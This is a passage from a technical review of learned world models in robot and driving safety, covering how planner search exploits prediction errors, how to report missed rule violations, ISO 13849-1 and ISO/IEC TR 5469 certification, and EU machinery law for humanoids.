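The team found the bias in all 12 model configurations it tested, and larger models were not reliably better at following the commanded actions. The exact size of the bias is unclear. For a pilot study with human annotators, the paper's table gives 35.7% for a model called Happy Horse, but its text gives 62.1%. The team did not run the altered actions on a robot but inferred from basic physics that they would fail.

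These results can be consistent with the Veo study, in which the predicted success rates were too low, because a model can underestimate the overall success rate and still predict success in attempts that fail. Suppose 80 of 100 real attempts succeed, and the model correctly predicts 60 of those successes but also predicts success in 10 of the 20 attempts that fail. Its predicted success rate is 70%, which is 10 percentage points too low, even though it has missed half of the failures.

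Driving models have the same problem, and there it bears more directly on human safety. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) points out that common driving datasets contain almost no collisions. Much of the data comes from professional drivers and safety operators, who usually resolve a dangerous situation before it becomes an accident. Models trained on these recordings therefore learn mainly from dangerous situations that ended well.

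Researchers gave two existing models, Vista and GEM, dashcam images from before 100 real accidents, along with the car's path. The predictions started about 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 seconds before impact. Every recording ended in a collision, but the models often generated a future without one.

The team then trained a new model on both ordinary driving and accident videos, including 6,194 crash clips. The training also gave extra weight to errors in the parts of the image that contain other road users. Without this weighting, most of the error would come from the background, because a pedestrian may fill only a small part of the image. A worker's hand beside a gripper would pose the same problem.

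Adding crashes to the training data could make a model predict crashes everywhere, so the team also tested 150 clips without a collision. Fifty of these came from the same archive as the accident videos, to check that the model had not just learned to associate grainy dashcam footage with crashes. The new model predicted real collisions better than the existing ones and kept its rate of false collisions relatively low. The team also tested it on recordings that were not in its training data, taken from a research van approaching a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart.

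This remedy is hard to apply to robots. Dashcams have recorded thousands of road accidents, but there seems to be no comparable archive of robot arms hitting workers. In recordings from a normal workplace, workers nearly always move their hands away from a closing gripper in time, and a model trained on those recordings may predict that they always will.

### Search that selects errors

A planner that searches through many predictions tends to pick those whose errors make a plan look better than it is, a problem that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls model exploitation. The same problem produces the falsely predicted escapes from danger that mislead latent safety filters.

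A simple calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the planner at the bench has 100 candidate motions, and each would actually leave a gap of 1.20 m at the moment the rule requires 1.26 m, so all of them are unsafe. The test requires a predicted gap of 1.34 m, which includes the 8 cm margin for prediction error calculated earlier. The errors in the predicted gaps are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.05 m.

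A candidate passes only if the model overestimates its gap by at least 0.14 m, or 2.8 standard deviations:

$$P(\text{one candidate passes}) = 1-\Phi(2.8) = 0.0026$$

$$P(\text{at least one of 100 passes}) = 1-(1-0.0026)^{100} \approx 0.23$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The test rejects any single unsafe motion 99.74% of the time, but the planner still has a 23% chance of finding one that passes. It will then carry out that motion, since no other candidate is likely to pass. The chance rises quickly with the number of candidates, and it also rises as the true gap gets closer to the limit.

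| Number of candidates | True gap 1.20 m | True gap 1.25 m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26% | 3.6% |
| 10 | 2.5% | 31% |
| 100 | 23% | 97% |
| 800 | 87% | More than 99.9% |

The planner sketched earlier tries 800 sequences before every action. Some may be safe in practice, but if an unsafe one also passes and gets the part to the worker sooner, it will have a higher task score.

Assuming independent errors exaggerates the effect in one respect, because candidates in the same rollout batch share one estimate of the worker's position, so their errors tend to rise and fall together. If all the errors were identical, the chance would fall back to 0.26%, but in those cases all 100 motions would pass at once. The assumption also leaves out the effect of the sketched planner's search, which draws new candidates near those with the largest predicted gaps and can move towards motions that the model consistently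 gets wrong.

A larger margin helps but makes the test stricter. To keep the chance of a wrong approval below 5% when 100 candidates are all just short of the 1.26 m limit, the test would have to require about 1.42 m instead of 1.34 m. With 800 candidates, it would need about 1.45 m. A more direct remedy is to calibrate the margin on motions that the planner selected, because their errors already include the effect of the search. The engineer would have to repeat the calibration whenever the number of candidates or the search method changed.

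A second check is effective if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. In the example, a second model with the same accuracy would wrongly accept the selected motion 0.26% of the time, which reduces the overall chance of wrongly accepting it from 23% to 0.06%. Two models trained on the same recordings are unlikely to make such independent errors. The errors are much more likely to be independent if the second check uses the worker's measured position.

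### Four possible outcomes

A rule test on a predicted motion has four possible outcomes, because the predicted motion and the real one can each pass or break the rule. The numbers below are invented, and they assume that an engineer ran 1,000 planned motions near a dummy and measured the real gap each time.

| | Rule kept in reality | Rule broken in reality |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicted to keep the rule** | Correct approval: 940 | Missed violation: 10 |
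| **Predicted to break the rule** | Needless stop: 40 | Correct rejection: 10 |

The model missed 10 of the 20 motions that broke the rule, even though its predictions were right for 950 of the 1,000 motions, or 95%. A model that approved every motion would catch no violations and still be 98% accurate, because 980 of the motions are harmless.

A safety study should therefore report missed violations both as a share of all real violations (50% here) and as a share of approved motions (about 1.1%). The first figure measures how well the model detects violations, and the second measures the risk to a worker when the robot carries out an approved motion. The study also has to count needless stops, since a model that rejects every motion never misses a violation.

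Published work on robots fills in only parts of this table. *WorldPhy* and *RoboProbe* fill in none of it because they contain no measured outcomes to compare with the generated videos. The two safety cases in the Veo study are correct rejections. *MiraBench* tests for missed task failures, not missed violations of safety rules. The driving study includes both real accidents and safe drives, so it covers all four outcomes, but for cars.

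Missed violations are the hardest to count. An engineer has to run motions that the model approved, with a dummy or an instrumented hand in the worker's place, and measure what happens. These should be motions that the planner selected. In the earlier example, the model would wrongly approve only about one in 390 randomly chosen unsafe motions, but the planner would find a wrongly approved motion in nearly a quarter of its searches.

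The number of real violations in a test limits how low a miss rate it can establish. If a model catches 100 out of 100 independent violations, its true miss rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. It would have to catch about 300 without a miss to show that the rate is below 1%.

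## Certifying a robot whose motion is learned

A world model that missed fewer than 1% of rule violations would be a good research result, but it wouldn't be reliable enough to trigger the stop that protects a worker. Suppose the worker walks up to the bench 60 times an hour and the arm has to stop each time. A system that misses 1% of these approaches would fail about once every 100 minutes. Such a stop must usually have less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

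### What an assessor asks for

An assessor examines each safety function separately rather than certifying that a robot is safe in general. A safety function is a defined response to a specific danger. One for the handover could be: "When anyone comes within 1.26 m of the moving arm, bring the arm to a standstill within 0.5 seconds and keep it there until someone resets it." The function needs a trigger, a response and a time limit so that it can be tested.

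The engineer then determines how reliable the function must be. Under ISO 13849-1, the main standard for safety-related machine controls, this depends on how badly the hazard could injure someone, how often people are exposed to it and whether they could avoid it. If the arm could cause permanent injury and the worker is often nearby, the function must meet performance level d if the worker can usually get out of the way, and level e if not.

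| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures in continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

Designers usually reach level d with two channels, so that a single fault can't disable the stop. Suppose either of two switches can cut the power to the motors. Each fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours on average, and the controller tests both every 24 hours. If the failures are independent, both switches fail on the same day at a rate of about 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. But if 2% of the failures disable both switches at once, perhaps because the cabinet overheats, those failures add 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour and account for almost all the risk. Assessors therefore look closely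 at anything the two channels share.

The last step is validation on the finished installation. For example, engineers measure the arm's stopping time at full speed with the heaviest part, then unplug a sensor and check that the arm stops. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025) reports that the new edition of the robot standard explicitly states reliability requirements that the old one only implied. The new edition also sorts robots into classes, each with its own requirements and test methods.

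### Why testing alone can't establish the figure

If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours of testing is e^(−λT). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁶ per hour, the test has to be long enough to make this chance 5% or less:

$$e^{-\lambda T}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T=\frac{\ln 20}{\lambda}\approx\frac{3.0}{10^{-6}}=3\ \text{million hours}$$

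One arm running day and night would need 342 years to complete the test, and 100 arms would need 3.4 years. A single failure during the test raises the required total to about 4.7 million hours. Retraining a network may change its behaviour anywhere, so strictly the count starts again with each new version. A developer who releases a version every month would need more than 4,000 arms in constant use to finish testing each version before the next.

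Conventional controls avoid this problem because engineers can calculate their failure rate from data on switches, sensors and relays, as in the two-channel example. Nobody can calculate a neural network's error rate this way from its individual weights.

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI in safety functions. According to the report, engineers can validate a stopping function by repeating the stop on site and analysing the results statistically, but a function that detects people needs a large test database, whose size depends on the target failure rate and the desired confidence.

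The bands in ISO 13849-1 also cover only dangerous failures of the control system, such as a switch that sticks. Strict development rules are supposed to keep errors out of conventional software, but a learned prediction can be wrong even when every component works as designed. If a world model places a worker 25 cm too far away, a robot with level d hardware could still hit them. ISO/IEC TR 5469 cites evidence that random hardware errors seldom do much harm to deep networks, which makes the hardware figure even less informative about the main risk.

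### An uncertified policy inside certified limits

Developers can avoid certifying the learned system by having a separate, certified monitor enforce limits on the robot's motion. The policy and its world model run on ordinary computers and propose motions. The monitor uses safety-rated sensors and stops the arm if it moves too fast, leaves its permitted space or comes too close to someone. The policy can't change the monitor's settings or cancel a stop. The loop that keeps a fail-safe trajectory ready is a sophisticated monitor of this kind.

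This arrangement lets a developer retrain the policy without recertifying the monitor, as long as the monitor's assumptions still hold. They may not if the new policy picks up heavier parts.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 calls the arrangement a safety cage and warns against limits that are too simple. The learned system may then do little more than follow the limiter, and the benefit of learning disappears. The report also sorts uses of AI into levels, from A for AI inside a safety system to D for AI that can't affect one. Applied to the bench, the levels would probably look like this:

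| Role of the world model | Usage level |
|---|---|
| Decides when the arm must stop | A1 |
| Checks the sensors behind the stop but makes no decisions | A2 |
| Helps engineers develop the stop but doesn't run in it | B1 or B2 |
| Plans motions and so affects how often the stop has to act | C |
| Plans motions, with no possible effect on the stop | D |

At levels A to C, the model must stop learning before the robot goes into service, while level D allows it to keep learning during use. Most planners for robots that work near people would belong at level C, because a planner can make emergency stops rarer by slowing the arm early or more frequent by moving it recklessly.

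A second scale classifies the technology by whether safety standards can handle it. Existing standards are enough for Class I, Class II needs additional methods, and nobody knew of adequate methods for Class III when the report appeared. A deep network is likely to be in Class II or III, although the ordinary software libraries that run it can be in Class I.

### What a world model would need to join the monitor

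A world model that decided when the arm must stop would be at level A1, so the developer would first have to show that it belongs in Class II. That requires a specification of what the model must predict, for which people, parts and lighting, and how accurately. The report lists the lack of such a specification as a basic problem with machine learning, because developers supply examples instead of exact requirements.

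The amount of testing needed depends heavily on how often the hazard occurs. With 60 approaches an hour, a limit of one failure in a million hours allows one miss in 60 million approaches, and showing that would take about 180 million approaches without a miss. Suppose instead that the model only has to recognise when the arm is about to spill hot liquid, which happens once in 100 hours. The same limit then allows one miss in 10,000 cases, and showing that would take about 30,000 independent cases without a miss, which would be expensive but not unreasonable to collect.

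The report describes a key assumption behind any statistical claim, which is that the test cases resemble real use. It also suggests giving rare but severe events a larger share of the input data than they have in practice.

The monitor would also have to detect unfamiliar input, which a network can misjudge with high confidence, and switch to a conventional backup while a safe stop is still possible. If a second network backs up the first, the report recommends separate teams, training data, labelling rules, sensors and hardware, so that the two are less likely to make the same mistakes. If 2% of one network's misses come from a gap in both networks' data, adding the second can't reduce the miss rate by more than a factor of 50.

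ISO/IEC TR 5469 contains only guidance, but its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will contain requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN, Part 1 covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI used to develop safety functions. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* gives application examples, and the comment period for its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. No part seems to be available in final form as of early October 2026.

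### The law in Europe and the standard in the United States

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It exempts machines specially designed for temporary research use in laboratories, which probably include many of the robots in the experiments described so far.

Annex I lists safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" among the products that need special scrutiny. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, states that an independent third party must assess products in this group. If such a system is built into a machine, the requirement applies only to that system. A world model that triggers the stop could be in this group, but a learned policy that only moves the arm is not, because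 it doesn't perform a safety function.

The European Union's regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a network that stops learning before sale. Read literally, it doesn't, because such a network no longer evolves. Cristal Standards (2025) argues that it does, because the network's behaviour evolved during training and is just as hard to predict. That is one commentator's view, but a manufacturer who relies on the literal reading takes a legal risk.

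Annex III sets requirements for machines with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy. Their control systems must keep the machine within its "defined task and movement space". They must also record data on the safety decisions of software-based safety systems and keep it for a year, and it must always be possible to correct the machine. Where relevant, the machine must communicate to its operators what it is going to do and why, in a way they can understand, so the interaction protocol of announcing a motion in advance becomes a legal requirement.

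The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, exempted machinery with high-risk AI from direct application of most of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. The exemption took effect on 27 July 2026. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation on matters such as risk management, accuracy, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Until there are suitable standards for AI in machinery, manufacturers may rely on those written for the AI Act.

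The Omnibus also clarifies which AI systems count as safety components under the AI Act. A system meant only for automation or efficiency doesn't perform a safety function just because it runs inside a machine, but a component still counts if its failure endangers people. A certified monitor might therefore help a manufacturer argue that the policy it monitors isn't a safety component, although no authority seems to have confirmed this.

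In the United States, the trade body A3 and the standards institute ANSI have adopted both parts of ISO 10218 as R15.06-2025 (van der Hoeven, 2025, *ANSI and A3 Publish Revised R15.06 Industrial Robot Safety Standard*). Canada is preparing to publish the same material under the designation Z434. R15.06 is a consensus standard, not a law, so it has no equivalent of the EU's compulsory third-party assessment.

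### What companies propose for humanoids

Humanoids fit these rules badly. The Machinery Regulation requires a machine to be stable enough not to fall over, but it also requires the power to the motors to be cut after a normal stop, which would make a standing humanoid collapse. The regulation allows the power to stay on if the control system monitors the standstill, but the engineer must then prove that the robot will keep its balance.

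*A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) presents the findings of a study group at the engineering association IEEE. It calls stability the critical bottleneck because the field most urgently needs performance measures and safety validation there. Most existing robot standards assume a machine that is bolted down or stays upright without actively balancing. The group suggests that the standards organisation ASTM should lead on test methods, IEEE on performance measures and ISO on safety thresholds. Without these, an assessor has no agreed way to test a claim that a humanoid rarely falls.

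The average humanoid in their data weighs 66 kg. If its centre of mass drops by 0.8 m in a fall, it releases about 520 J, roughly a thousand times the 0.49 J that SARA shield allows for a blunt contact. Only part of that energy would reach someone underneath, but limiting arm speed does not reduce it. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and likewise found that safety standards lag behind the technology.

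Nvidia is meanwhile promoting its own safety framework, Halos, for testing robots before deployment and monitoring them afterwards. According to Business Report, which summarises a Bloomberg article, Halos combines the robot's own computers with external sensors, so that one system can override another that has misread the scene. A Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint in July 2026 describes an Nvidia safety system for humanoids that stops the robot when conditions are unsafe and otherwise lets it keep working. Neither article gives a failure rate or test results to support the company's claims.

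Fort Robotics also works with external sensors. Its software combines data from several devices to give a robot people's positions and postures. A camera above the bench could detect a hand that the arm hides from the robot's own cameras. However, the extra link takes time, and if it delays the robot's reaction by 0.1 seconds, the required gap in the handover grows by 0.26 m. The Machinery Regulation also requires that a lost connection not create a hazard, and a humanoid that loses its connection may need several steps to reach a safe standstill.

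Other makers try to reduce the danger mechanically. Neura Robotics claims its 80 kg humanoid will fold in on itself if it can't recover its balance, and Dexmate avoids the problem by using a heavy wheeled base. Agility's humanoids already work in an auto-parts factory, but inside a Plexiglas cage.

### Are certified outer limits enough?

The argument for relying on the monitor is that engineers can verify it without understanding the policy and can set its limits low enough to make contact harmless. Brad Porter, who runs the robot maker Cobot, makes a related point in Mint. His wheeled robots move at walking speed and lack a crushing grip, so he sees no need for them to put much energy into the space around them.

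The opposing argument is that the danger often depends on context that a monitor of distance and speed can't detect, such as whether a cup is full. Nvidia's Amit Goel argues in the same article that the safety system and the working system must exchange information often and with much more context. European law raises the same difficulty because it confines the machine to a defined task as well as a defined space, and a robot whose policy picks up a knife instead of a bracket may be outside its task even if it stays within its space.

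A monitor can handle some unknown context by always applying the strictest limit. Under SARA shield's energy limits, the handover arm may approach a hand on the bench at 0.29 m/s with a blunt part but at only 0.06 m/s with an edged one. If the monitor can't distinguish the two, every part must move at 0.06 m/s, and the last 60 cm of the handover takes 10 seconds instead of 2. The lower speed still wouldn't protect the worker from being handed a part that is too hot to hold.

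In a factory, the engineer can often remove the uncertainty, for example with a fixture that holds only blunt, cool parts. Certified outer limits may well be enough there. In a home, nobody can control what the robot picks up, so the second position is stronger.

The most practical compromise is to let the learned system tighten the certified limits but never loosen them. If the world model recognises a sharp edge, it can slow the arm to 0.06 m/s. If it misses the edge, the arm is no more dangerous than it would have been without the model, unless slowing down is itself a hazard. This fits usage level C, which includes AI that provides extra protection and whose failure isn't critical. But if the model may also raise the speed from 0.06 to 0.29 m/s because a part looks blunt, one wrong label can send a sharp edge towards a hand at almost five times the permitted speed. The system Nvidia describes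 both tightens and loosens limits, since it also decides when the robot may keep working, and that decision would need the full evidence required for a safety function.

The drawback of the compromise is that an assessor can't count uncertified protections toward the robot's safety. If only the world model can recognise a hazard, the manufacturer still has to certify the model to recognise it or keep the hazard out of the robot's task.
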